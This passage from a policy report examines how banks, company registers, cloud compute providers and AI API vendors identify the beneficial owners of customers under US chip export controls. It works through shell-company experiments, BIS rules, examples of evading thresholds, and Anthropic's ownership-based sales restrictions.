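To test banks, the same researchers formed real companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, describes 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks. Of those emails, 22.7 per cent got a reply. Assistants wrote under their own names and asked what documents the bank would need to open an account. They did not lie to the banks, but they did not mention the study.

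The place of incorporation set the level of risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from a network of investigative journalists, lists companies in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, which signalled secrecy, and in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which signalled corruption. A trust and a company in Pakistan signalled a risk of terrorist financing. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the comparison. The emails also gave a randomly chosen business revenue of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

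The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract published with Findley, Nielson and Sharman's replication data describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects, and unresponsive to reward. This milder wording fits the results better, because banks did refuse the Pakistani entities and openly secretive customers more often. But the rules intend banks to ask riskier customers for more evidence. The banks did not do this, and seem to have simply accepted or refused them.

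Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that large organisations follow standard procedures that leave little room for judgement. This would explain why a customer with sixty times the revenue got much the same treatment. A company selling AI chips likewise cannot assume that its staff will look harder at a customer because the order is large.

In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank did not specify that they had to be the owner's. The assistant who wrote the email could have satisfied the request with her own passport, and the bank would have verified her identity without learning who controlled the company.

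Neither experiment tested what happens after the first exchange of emails, and some banks might have discovered the gap before they opened an account. On the other hand, the experiments recorded only which documents firms asked for, not whether they could recognise a false one. A company agent that asked for a certified passport would count as fully compliant even if the passport belonged to a paid stand-in.

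### What registers get wrong

A public register of company owners could save each seller from investigating every customer from scratch, if its entries are right. The United Kingdom requires most companies to name their "persons with significant control". *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), published by Companies House, which runs the register, defines them as people who own or control a company. They may hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning any of the company.

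For years nobody checked the entries in the UK's company register. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another called XXXXXX. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before a company can form, and its controllers have had to do so within 14 days afterwards. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of live companies had complied after a year. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives a more exact figure of 88.1 per cent on 11 November.

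By the end of June 2026, 42 per cent of controllers had confirmed a verified identity, compared with 55 per cent of directors, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). Many controllers still had months left before their deadline, so the gap does not prove that they had something to hide.

Verification led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and Companies House found 14,000 wrong addresses for controllers. Against more than 12 million verified appointments, the corrections are a small number:

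75,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 0.6 per cent

The check establishes that a named person exists and has given the right details, so its results do not give an error rate for ownership. The entry from Heaven would fail, but a stand-in with a genuine passport would pass. A seller would need to know how many companies named the wrong controller before and after the change, and nobody has published that comparison.

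The UK's register of overseas entities, which covers foreign companies that own property in the country, is easier to audit because researchers can compare it with land records. According to the University of Warwick's *Catch me if you can* (2023), such companies held 152,000 properties in England and Wales, and the public could not see who really owned 109,000 of them. For 54,000, even law enforcement agencies did not know. The company was missing from the register altogether for 15,000 of these, and the register lacked essential information for the other 39,000.

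109,000 − 54,000 = 55,000

So for about half of the anonymous properties, the authorities had information that the public did not. Better verification would not help an outsider in those cases.

Some companies report that they have no beneficial owner. The share of registered properties held by such companies rose from 9.1 per cent in December 2022 to 19.2 per cent in a later count, according to GB News' *Foreign owners 'hiding' £190billion worth of UK property across 45,000 homes*. These reports can be true. Companies must name anyone who holds more than 25 per cent or has significant influence or control, as Tax Policy Associates' *Map showing UK properties owned by offshore companies* explains, and a company with five equal and independent shareholders has no such person. But a group of owners can also make this report after deliberately dividing their shares to avoid being named.

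Other companies name a nominee who stands in for the real owner. Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2024), which reviewed filings by 19,790 overseas entities, recommends that Companies House look for nominees and make further enquiries. This is harder to automate than a passport check because an official has to question a form that appears to be in order.

### Four holders of 24 per cent and one of 4 per cent

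Suppose a company that wants to rent AI chips has five shareholders. Four hold 24 per cent each, and the fifth, Lin, holds 4 per cent. Lin recruited the others, paid for their shares and tells them how to vote.

| Test | Whom it finds |
|---|---|
| More than 25 per cent of the shares | Nobody |
| 25 per cent or more | Nobody |
| 20 per cent or more | The four large shareholders |
| Control by any means | Lin, if the evidence comes to light |

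Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent makes the result look better, because the seller now has four names and perhaps four genuine passports, but it still doesn't identify Lin. The seller has no reason to ask about a shareholder with 4 per cent. Lin would appear on the list at a threshold of 4 per cent, but would look like the least important owner. Lin could also transfer that stake to a cousin and still control the company without owning any shares.

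Lin does not even need all four. An ordinary shareholder vote usually requires more than half, so two of them are enough, and with three Lin passes the 75 per cent that UK law requires for major changes:

24 + 24 + 4 = 52

24 + 24 + 24 + 4 = 76

UK law tries to deal with this by treating people who have agreed to vote together as if each held their combined stake, so all five should be on the register. But the company has to report the arrangement, and Lin controls the company. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not help either, since none of the five is on the Entity List.

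A seller would need evidence from outside the share registers to find Lin. The most useful would be the source of the money used to buy the shares, since four independent investors rarely pay from one person's bank account. Loan agreements, powers of attorney and the list of people who can approve payments would also help. Unanimous shareholder votes are weaker evidence, because routine votes are often unanimous in honest companies.

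The seller can also ask each shareholder to sign a statement that nobody else directs their vote. A stand-in may well sign it, so the statement is mainly useful later. If it proves false, the seller has a reason to cancel the contract, and a prosecutor may be able to charge the signer with making a false statement.

Trusts create a similar difficulty, because a trustee legally holds the shares for somebody else's benefit. According to a UK Government (2026) letter to a parliamentary committee, a trustee with more than 25 per cent of a company counts as a controller, but a beneficiary counts only if they exercise, or have the right to exercise, significant influence or control over the trust. A seller may therefore see the name of a professional trustee in London and nothing about the family in Shenzhen that benefits.

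### Who may look at the records

Most of the places in this trade collect some ownership information, but few let a foreign seller see it. Reporting thresholds also differ, so the same company can have a reportable owner in Malaysia and none in Singapore.

| Place | Share threshold | Who can see the owner |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 25% | Anyone, for most UK companies |
| European Union, under rules that apply from July 2027 | 25% or more | Authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties and people with a legitimate interest |
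| Singapore | More than 25% | Authorities |
| Hong Kong | More than 25% | Law enforcement officers, who inspect a register that the company keeps |
| Malaysia | 20% or more | Authorities and a limited group of authorised people |
| United Arab Emirates | 25% or more | Authorities |

All six also have some form of control test, so a company should report more than the owners who meet the threshold. Singapore has gone a little further since 2025 by making public whether a director or shareholder has declared that they are a nominee, but not whom they act for. A seller that sees such a declaration at least knows to ask who that is.

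EU countries once had to open their registers to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers* because it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and a company's prospective business partners who want to avoid a link to money laundering. A server maker worried about an American export rule has a less certain claim to access.

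The United States has moved further from disclosure. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners. About 20,000 foreign companies are still covered, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

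A dormant Texas company like Hao Global no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it. Sellers have lost little directly, because the database was never open to the public, but investigators have lost a quick way to connect one shell company with another. The Treasury argues that the reports burdened millions of law-abiding businesses, which is a fair complaint, since very few of them could have had anything to do with crime. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues, by contrast, that ownership records should become a tool of national security.

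A seller can get around some of these restrictions by requiring the customer to provide its own filing before a sale. The filing is evidence only of what the company told the registrar, but it is still useful because a company that lies about its owner has to keep what it tells the seller consistent with what it filed.

### How far the results apply to cloud and AI companies

American company agents are probably the best comparison for cloud and AI firms, because they too worked without a licence or regular inspection. If so, a large share of providers would ask customers for little information unless required to. The November 2026 chip rule calls for robust due diligence from data centres that use advanced chips, but it applies only above a threshold of computing power, and no inspector routinely checks compliance. Unlike a one-person agency in Wyoming, a large cloud company also has a reputation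 and a supply of chips to protect.

The number of providers matters as much as their average quality, since a barred customer needs only one that does not ask. If each provider has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the customer without identification, as in the second round of the agent experiment, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

With 5 providers: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

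With 25 providers: 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93 per cent

Only a few companies offer frontier models directly, so better checks at each of them could make a real difference. Many more firms rent out chips or resell access, and a few careless ones can undermine the checks at the others.

An AI provider could easily repeat the banks' mistake with identity documents. If it verifies the person who opens an account, it may be checking an employee, a reseller or an assistant. In the example of the five shareholders, Lin's office manager could pass with her own passport. The provider could easily ask for the owner's documents as well, but it would then have to decide whether to believe that the person named in them is the owner.

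Cloud and AI companies have an advantage over company agents because they see a customer's logins and payments every day. An agent may have little contact with a client after forming the company. If one administrator in Shenzhen controls the accounts of a supposedly Malaysian firm, that is better evidence of who runs it than five names in a share register. It does not prove ownership, since honest companies also hire administrators abroad.

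Banks also monitor their customers' transactions for years, but the experiments ended before any monitoring could begin, so they don't show whether it makes up for a weak initial check. Researchers could test this by adapting the bank study to cloud providers. They would form real companies with openly different parent companies, rent a small amount of computing power, and record which providers asked about ownership at the start and which asked only after seeing how the companies used it.

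## What a cloud provider can learn about who owns its customer

Know-your-customer checks on rented computing power can continue throughout the rental. They have six steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step | What the provider can use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Registration papers, contact details, payment method | Many company agents skipped this step when strangers wrote to them |
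| Find its owners and controllers | Ownership filings, shareholders' agreements, source of funds | Weak: banks often failed to ask for the owner's documents, and registers accept stand-ins |
| Judge the stated use | Business plan, size of the order, type of cluster | Little: a false purpose is hard to disprove in advance |
| Watch the actual use | Logins, payments, chip-hours | Good records of quantity; unknown success at revealing owners |
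| Report suspicious customers | A regulator or other providers | American banks reported little until a regulator fined one |
| Refuse or cut off | Closing the account | Works at once, but only against a customer the provider has identified |

When the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies in 2021 what data they collected from new customers, their answers varied, though most required an email address and a method of payment. A provider can learn little from either about who owns the customer.

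### The first full scheme

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the first full scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The scheme would apply to companies that sell access to computing power, mostly cloud companies, and would cover only customers whose use could produce a frontier model. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, with regular reviews.

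Their threshold counts the operations a customer has performed in total. A provider can work this out from its own bills, because it charges by the chip-hour. Take a tenant with 757 H100s, just below the BIS threshold for remote access, running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. It completes about 2.59 × 10²² operations a day. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the tenant would reach it after:

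10²⁵ ÷ (2.59 × 10²²) ≈ 386 days

Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent, which this tenant would pass after about 193 and 309 days. BIS counts capacity at one moment, so the same tenant could stay for years without triggering the November 2026 rule. A cumulative count catches slow projects, but it also flags companies merely for being long-term customers.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identity of every beneficial owner. It would check these against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer was subletting it, and watch for changes. It would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include network addresses in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from it, unclear funding,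 and orders far bigger than leading models normally need.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected it to push those customers towards Chinese or other foreign suppliers, and they valued a provider's ability to cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They wanted the Entity List to apply to large rentals, and they wanted to use the reports to judge whether stricter rules were needed.

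Egan and Heim's scheme was too optimistic about ownership. They assumed that customers would have the information ready because their banks had already demanded it, but banks in the field experiment often did not specify that they wanted the owner's documents. They also expected help from the American ownership reports that began in January 2024, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from filing them. They did foresee that determined customers would hide behind shell companies, and proposed that a government team investigate some customers itself. That is realistic only if the number of customers above the threshold is in the dozens rather than the thousands.

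They also left out inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A Chinese company could therefore have rented chips to serve a chatbot to millions of people without necessarily being covered by the scheme.

### The 2024 proposal and the bills in Congress

The US government proposed a much broader version three months later. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to run a customer identification programme for every account, including free trials. It was mainly aimed at foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive.

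Each provider would have had to collect a customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach or administer the account. It would have had to collect the same details for beneficial owners, under the same definition Egan and Heim used. It would then have had to verify foreign customers and foreign owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were, and to state in its programme when it would refuse, monitor or close an account if it could not.

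American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run such checks, and to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. These duties would have covered services sold through at least one intermediary, which most chip export rules did not do at the time.

The proposal still had two large gaps for chip controls. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a subsidiary in Johor would have had no duties under it. It also required providers to verify only foreign customers. A company like Hao Global, the dormant Texas firm that bought chips with money from China, would have filled in a form, and the provider could have accepted the company as American without checking further.

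Some companies that commented on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. Others worried about the cost and about losing foreign customers to suppliers that asked fewer questions. The cost would have fallen unevenly. Most members of the trade group i2Coalition are small or medium-sized businesses (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024), and the proposal covered ordinary web services as well as AI clusters. BIS offered some relief, such as letting resellers adopt their supplier's identity-check programme and exempting providers with good defences against abuse.

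BIS did not turn the proposal into a rule within a year. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rested on a separate order he had signed in January 2021.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let BIS control remote access to chips under the 2018 export control act, including access by a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, a case the November 2026 rule appears to miss. But the bill needs more than a House vote to become law, and even the power to control remote access would not help a provider identify its customer.

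According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help a provider that has suspicions but fears breaching its customer's confidentiality, though it would do little about a provider that prefers not to look for misuse.

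Banks set a discouraging precedent for relying on companies' goodwill. American law required them to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. In 1985 a regulator fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim note that after the fine, reporting rose sharply and customers also became more evasive.

### Who checks the users of H200s in China

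One kind of customer check for remote users has been in force since January 2026. It applies to licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which BIS now considers case by case for buyers in China instead of presuming that it will refuse. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the applicant to list remote users with ties to China or seven other places, describe the buyer's KYC procedures, and explain how the site will limit rentals for training and for running models.

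The buyer in China therefore does the checking. A Chinese cloud company knows its local customers better than an American exporter could, but it has little commercial reason to turn away a Chinese military contractor. BIS cannot easily send an inspector to see whether it has done so. The list of users also covers only those at the time the exporter applies, and a cloud company's customers change every month.

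BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork:

(28.3 × 60) ÷ 100 ≈ 17 minutes per application

That estimate may cover filling in a form, but it can't cover tracing the owners of even one remote user. Either it leaves out most of the work, or BIS expects exporters to pass on what the buyer tells them.

The rule is also stricter towards Chinese companies that have moved or expanded abroad. BIS still presumes it will refuse exports of H200-class chips to a company outside China if its headquarters or parent company is in China. A firm in Shenzhen can get a case-by-case review for chips it will use in Shenzhen, but its subsidiary in Penang faces a presumption of refusal. Buying these chips through a foreign subsidiary therefore weakens a Chinese company's legal position, provided the seller knows about the parent.

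### Tenants whose names the operators knew

The best-known foreign rentals by Chinese companies before November 2026 did not depend on hidden owners. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the local conglomerate YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, owns all of Speedmatrix.

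If that account is right, Speedmatrix knew exactly whom it was serving. YTL may have known much less, because a landlord sees a tenant's name, rent and electricity use but doesn't need to know who logs in. BIS acknowledged in guidance from January 2025 that one party may own a data centre, another guard it, another own the chips and another control or use them. A duty placed on "the data centre" could easily fall on the company that knows least about who uses the chips.

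The Wall Street Journal investigated 32 racks of Blackwell chips in Indonesia and identified the telecoms company as Indosat and the Chinese user as INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At 72 chips each, the racks held 2,304, nearly seven times the number of B200s needed to exceed the threshold for remote access. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka through the Japanese company Datasection.

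Renting chips to a Chinese company was generally lawful at the time, but buying them "for" one without a licence was not. An operator that ordered racks after signing up a Chinese tenant was therefore in a weaker legal position than one that already had spare machines.

These rentals are weak evidence about whether KYC checks work. A basic check would have identified Alibaba, and the operator could still have accepted it. Large Chinese companies had no strong reason to hide while renting was lawful. The November rule gives them one, so future tenants will probably be harder to identify than the ones journalists found.

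### Since the November rule

The first reported consequences for these arrangements apply to companies listed by name. The day after BIS listed Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies, Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026). The country's investment agency was to notify every operator, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026), and only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are listed under Malaysia.

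This was advice, not an order, though a Malaysian operator that depends on American chips is likely to take it seriously. The advice concerns seven companies that ran or might run the machines, but not Alibaba. Another operator could take over the same racks and offer Alibaba the same service, subject to the separate licence rule.

Under that rule, an operator that already serves such a customer can seek a licence before the February deadline, end the contract, reduce the customer's share or look for a different way to count it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Real separation could make the rule easier to follow, but an operator could also separate sites only on paper to keep each one below the limit.

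The effect on Chinese AI companies depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many rentals go undetected. ChinaTalk's median estimates give a rough upper limit for the whole country. They put computing power rented abroad at 1,026,000 H100 equivalents out of 2,842,000. If all of it disappeared, the rest would need longer to do the same work:

2,842,000 ÷ (2,842,000 − 1,026,000) ≈ 1.56

A project that would have taken 100 days would then take about 156, or about 137 if a quarter of the rented computing power remained available. These are averages, and the effect would vary widely by company. A company that owns most of its chips would hardly notice, while one that rents nearly everything might have to postpone its next model. Chinese companies could also replace some of the lost computing power with H200s, if both governments allow them in.

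### What an operator sees that a bank does not

A cloud operator has better records of its customer's work than a bank or a customs office, but a narrower view of its business.

| | Cloud operator | Bank | Customs office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Who pays its own bills | Most payments through the customer's account | The declared price |
| Location of users | Network addresses, which a customer can disguise | Logins to the bank account | An importer's address |
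| People in control | Account administrators | Authorised signatories and the ownership file | The named importer |
| Size and length of use | Exact number of chips and hours | Sums of money | Quantity of goods at the border |
| Purpose | Type of cluster and traffic patterns | The stated reason for a payment | A product code |
| Other suppliers | Normally none | Any that the customer pays from the same account | All declared imports into that country |

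Payments are the best place to look for an owner. If a Malaysian start-up with little revenue rents 1,000 chips and a company in Hangzhou pays for them, the operator has good reason to ask about that company. But a careful customer will first move the money through a bank account in Singapore. The operator would then see only the transfer from Singapore, while the Singapore bank could see the one from Hangzhou.

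Network addresses are less reliable. An address in China is a useful warning, though an honest Malaysian company may employ engineers in Shenzhen. An address in Malaysia is almost no evidence of who owns the customer, because a Chinese company can send its traffic through an office in Kuala Lumpur. Working hours don't help either, since China, Malaysia and Singapore share a time zone.

Staff accounts are harder to disguise over a long period. Someone has to create users, approve spending and request support when jobs fail. If those people all work for another company, or keep administrator rights after their employer has supposedly sold the business, the provider has evidence of who controls the customer. It must still rule out that they work for a contractor that manages computing for many clients.

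A cloud provider can tell what a customer is probably doing from the size and length of its jobs. A thousand chips that work together without a break for two months are probably training a model, whereas activity on a service for users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Egan and Heim thought that a provider could tell the difference from the type of cluster, the connections between chips and the chip-hours, without access to the customer's data. Some providers have deliberately made such access impossible, in a service called confidential computing. But a training run looks much the same whether a Malaysian or a Chinese company owns it, so these measurements are mainly useful for checking what a customer says it is doing. For example, a provider could question a firm that claims to need 1,000 chips for a customer service chatbot but appears to have no customers.

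### Finding 100 hidden customers among 50,000

An invented example shows why even a fairly accurate check creates a great deal of work. A cloud provider has 50,000 business customers. Companies in a restricted country secretly control 100 of them. The provider's check flags 80 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

100 × 0.80 = 80 true alarms

49,900 × 0.02 = 998 false alarms

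80 ÷ (80 + 998) ≈ 7.4 per cent

So 998 of the 1,078 flagged customers, more than nine in ten, are innocent. If an analyst needs five hours for each alarm, the provider must pay for 5,390 hours of work, or about three people for a year, which a large company can afford. The innocent customers could suffer more than the provider, particularly if it suspends their accounts during the investigation.

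Now the provider checks only customers with very large rentals. There are 200 of them, and 20 are secretly controlled from the restricted country. With the same error rates:

20 × 0.80 = 16 true alarms

180 × 0.02 = 3.6 false alarms

16 ÷ (16 + 3.6) ≈ 82 per cent

The check has not become any more accurate. It does better because hidden customers make up a tenth of this group, compared with one in 500 of all customers. It now misses 84 of the 100 hidden customers, but most of those use little computing power. If the 20 large ones rent 2,000 chips each and the 80 small ones rent 50 each, hidden customers use 44,000 chips in total:

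Checking everyone: 44,000 × 0.80 = 35,200 chips found

Checking large rentals: 16 × 2,000 = 32,000 chips found

The provider still finds 73 per cent of the chips, down from 80 per cent, while the number of alarms falls from 1,078 to about 20. It could spend several days on each alarm, visit the customer's office and call its bank.

This result depends on how often the check wrongly flags honest customers. Large customers often have complicated ownership, so the check might flag 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would then produce 18 false alarms, and slightly fewer than half of all alarms would be right, which is still far better than checking everyone. The result also assumes that hidden customers will keep renting in large blocks once they know that large blocks attract attention.

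A provider that wants to screen every customer could check the 1,078 flagged customers again, using different evidence. If the first check used ownership papers and the second used payments, and both had the same error rates, about 64 true alarms and 20 false ones would remain. But this assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, and a shell company with false papers may well have a carefully arranged bank account too.

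### One customer with several landlords

Suppose a barred company wants 3,000 H100s. It sets up four companies, and each rents 750 from a different operator. Each operator correctly counts its own customer as just below the BIS threshold, and if the operators have no links with one another, none of them counts all 3,000.

Banks call this problem structuring. When American banks had to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars a day, some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount, and Congress eventually made that an offence. A similar offence for computing power would let prosecutors bring charges, but they would still have to discover that the four tenants were connected.

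Splitting the chips makes it harder to train a single big model. Egan and Heim's scheme was about training frontier models, so in 2023 they could reasonably treat splitting as a secondary problem. Splitting matters more for a control that aims to limit everything a Chinese company does with rented chips.

The obvious reply is to combine the counts. Each operator could report rentals above a lower level, say 76 H100s, to a central office that adds up the totals for each owner. To stay below that level everywhere, the company would need:

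3,000 ÷ 75 = 40 separate rentals

Forty rentals require forty contracts and, if each is to be in a different name, forty companies and bank accounts. Each rental also carries some risk that a provider will notice something suspicious. Shared reporting would therefore make splitting considerably more expensive, even if it did not always expose the owner.

The central office could add up the totals only if it could tell that two customers were the same. The tenant would use a different company name each time, so the names would not match. A shared owner would match if the companies named the real one and the operators recorded an identity number, which is on Egan and Heim's list. BIS left national identification numbers out of its 2024 proposal as too burdensome, so officials would have had to compare names and addresses, which works poorly when thousands of people share a name and spellings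 vary. The account that pays the bills might be a better way to link the customers.

Operators could also compare their customer lists directly. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Honest customers who use several clouds would also appear as matches, so a match would justify adding up that customer's totals across clouds, but not refusing service.

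Cloud companies could fairly object that exchanging customer information directly raises problems under competition law. Companies that know how much each customer buys from their rivals can use that knowledge to raise prices or avoid competing for the same business. American regulators have said that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause such problems, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for computing power. A government office that receives the reports and sends back only warnings would avoid most of this problem, since no company would see another's customers.

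A central office would make the privacy problem worse, however. A company's use of AI chips can show when it is preparing a new model, and a leak from the office would reveal this for the whole industry at once. Operators in Malaysia or Germany would also send customer details to Washington, possibly in breach of their own countries' data protection laws. An office in each country could instead keep the records and exchange only totals for owners who pass the limit, much as national financial intelligence units share findings about money laundering. But an owner could still rent from an operator in a country that did not join, and that rental would be missing from the totals.

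Cost is the weakest objection if the duty is limited to large users. American financial institutions spent an estimated 40.7 billion dollars to prevent financial crime in 2022, but they have to monitor a vast number of accounts and payments. In the invented example, 200 customers rent at a very large scale. Several times as many might rent more than 76 chips, and the operator already counts their chip-hours to bill them. Reporting the payer, the declared owners and the number of chips would add little work, and the provider would not need to read any customer's data. A shared count on these terms seems worth its costs, though it should start with countries that host many AI chips and already cooperate on chip controls.

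## How ownership limits on model APIs have worked

A company that uses a frontier model through an API needs no AI chips of its own, so limits on chips and rented computing don't affect it directly. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The companies that sell access therefore set most of the limits themselves in their contracts, and enforce them by refusing customers or closing accounts.

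### From location to ownership

The older limits depend on where people use a model. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Google restricts its Gemini API to a published list of countries. Anthropic's (2024) terms for selling Claude through Google's cloud likewise allowed customers and their users to use the model only in countries Anthropic supported. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore met that condition as long as it used Claude in Singapore.

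On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred any organisation controlled through its ownership from a place where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any customer "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule took effect immediately and also applies to customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services. The rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

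The word "includes" makes majority ownership one example of control, not the limit of the rule. A Chinese company with 40 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board could still make a customer ineligible. The 50 per cent example also applies only to ownership by companies. If a founder in Shenzhen personally owns all of a Singapore firm, only the broader wording about control could cover her firm.

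Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it multiplies indirect stakes or counts them level by level, as American sanctions law does. The choice matters little when a Chinese company owns a majority at every level, because it controls the customer either way.

Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also says that subsidiaries might distil its models and compete with American companies. A customer could pose the legal risk without the competitive one, or the reverse.

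### Lantern as an API customer

Founders from China own 45 per cent of Lantern, the hypothetical Singapore AI developer, and a Chinese company owns 30 per cent. The results below apply both the ownership rule and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which limit where and for what purpose a customer may use Claude.

| Question | Lantern's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies headquartered in unsupported regions own more than half? | They own 30 per cent | The majority-ownership example does not apply |
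| Does its ownership subject it to control from China? | This depends on where the founders live and on any voting agreement | Barred if the answer is yes |
| Where would people use Claude? | Mostly in Beijing, where its engineers work | Use in Beijing breaks the terms, whoever owns Lantern |
| What would Lantern use it for? | Developing its own models | Barred if it trains competing models on Claude's answers |

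Ownership is the hardest of the four questions to answer. If the founders live in Singapore and vote independently, the Chinese company cannot decide anything alone, and Lantern may be eligible. If the founders have agreed to follow the company's instructions, Lantern is ineligible, but that agreement may be private.

Where the engineers work is much easier to establish, and it would rule out most of what Lantern wants to do. It is also hard to get around, because Lantern would have to move the engineers or give Claude only to its staff in Singapore. Moving the chief executive might be enough to change the result under the American headquarters test, but it would help Lantern little here.

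### What providers ask a customer to prove

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the checks it is introducing for some uses. Individuals need physical photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks users for more information, such as a government identity document, to confirm that they are eligible.

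Neither company mentions beneficial owners in these descriptions. Anthropic has a rule about ownership, but its published list of required information covers only the organisation and the person filling in the form. Its sales staff may ask large customers for more. Anthropic can also use a registration number to look up a company in a public register, though in Singapore, for instance, only the authorities can see the register of controllers.

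Anthropic's contract requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. But the customer's warranties cover its authority to sign and its rights to the material it submits, not its ownership. The contract also forbids a customer to assign its rights without consent, but this does not ordinarily stop the customer's owners from selling their shares. If Megaspeed had been an API customer, it could have kept the same account while changing hands twice in eight months.

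It would help if the contract also required the customer to name its ultimate parent and everyone who controls it, and to report any change within, say, 14 days. This wouldn't stop a dishonest customer from lying, but an honest customer later bought by Chinese investors would have a clear duty to tell Anthropic.

Anthropic's contract lets it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the regional policy or the ban on training competing models. It may also end any contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore drop a suspected shell company without proving who controlled it, which a prosecutor would have to do.

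Stricter checks are most practical for models that few customers can use. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5, but it lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and had a more limited release. If its customer list is short, Anthropic could examine each customer's owners. This would protect Mythos 5, but a barred company might get much of what it wants from Fable 5.

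The US government has also intervened directly, with an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to both models in June 2026. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find internal tools that used the models and consider disabling them until they confirmed that access was lawful. Such an order works quickly because the provider still has the weights, but it also disrupts honest customers.

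### What Anthropic found in 2026

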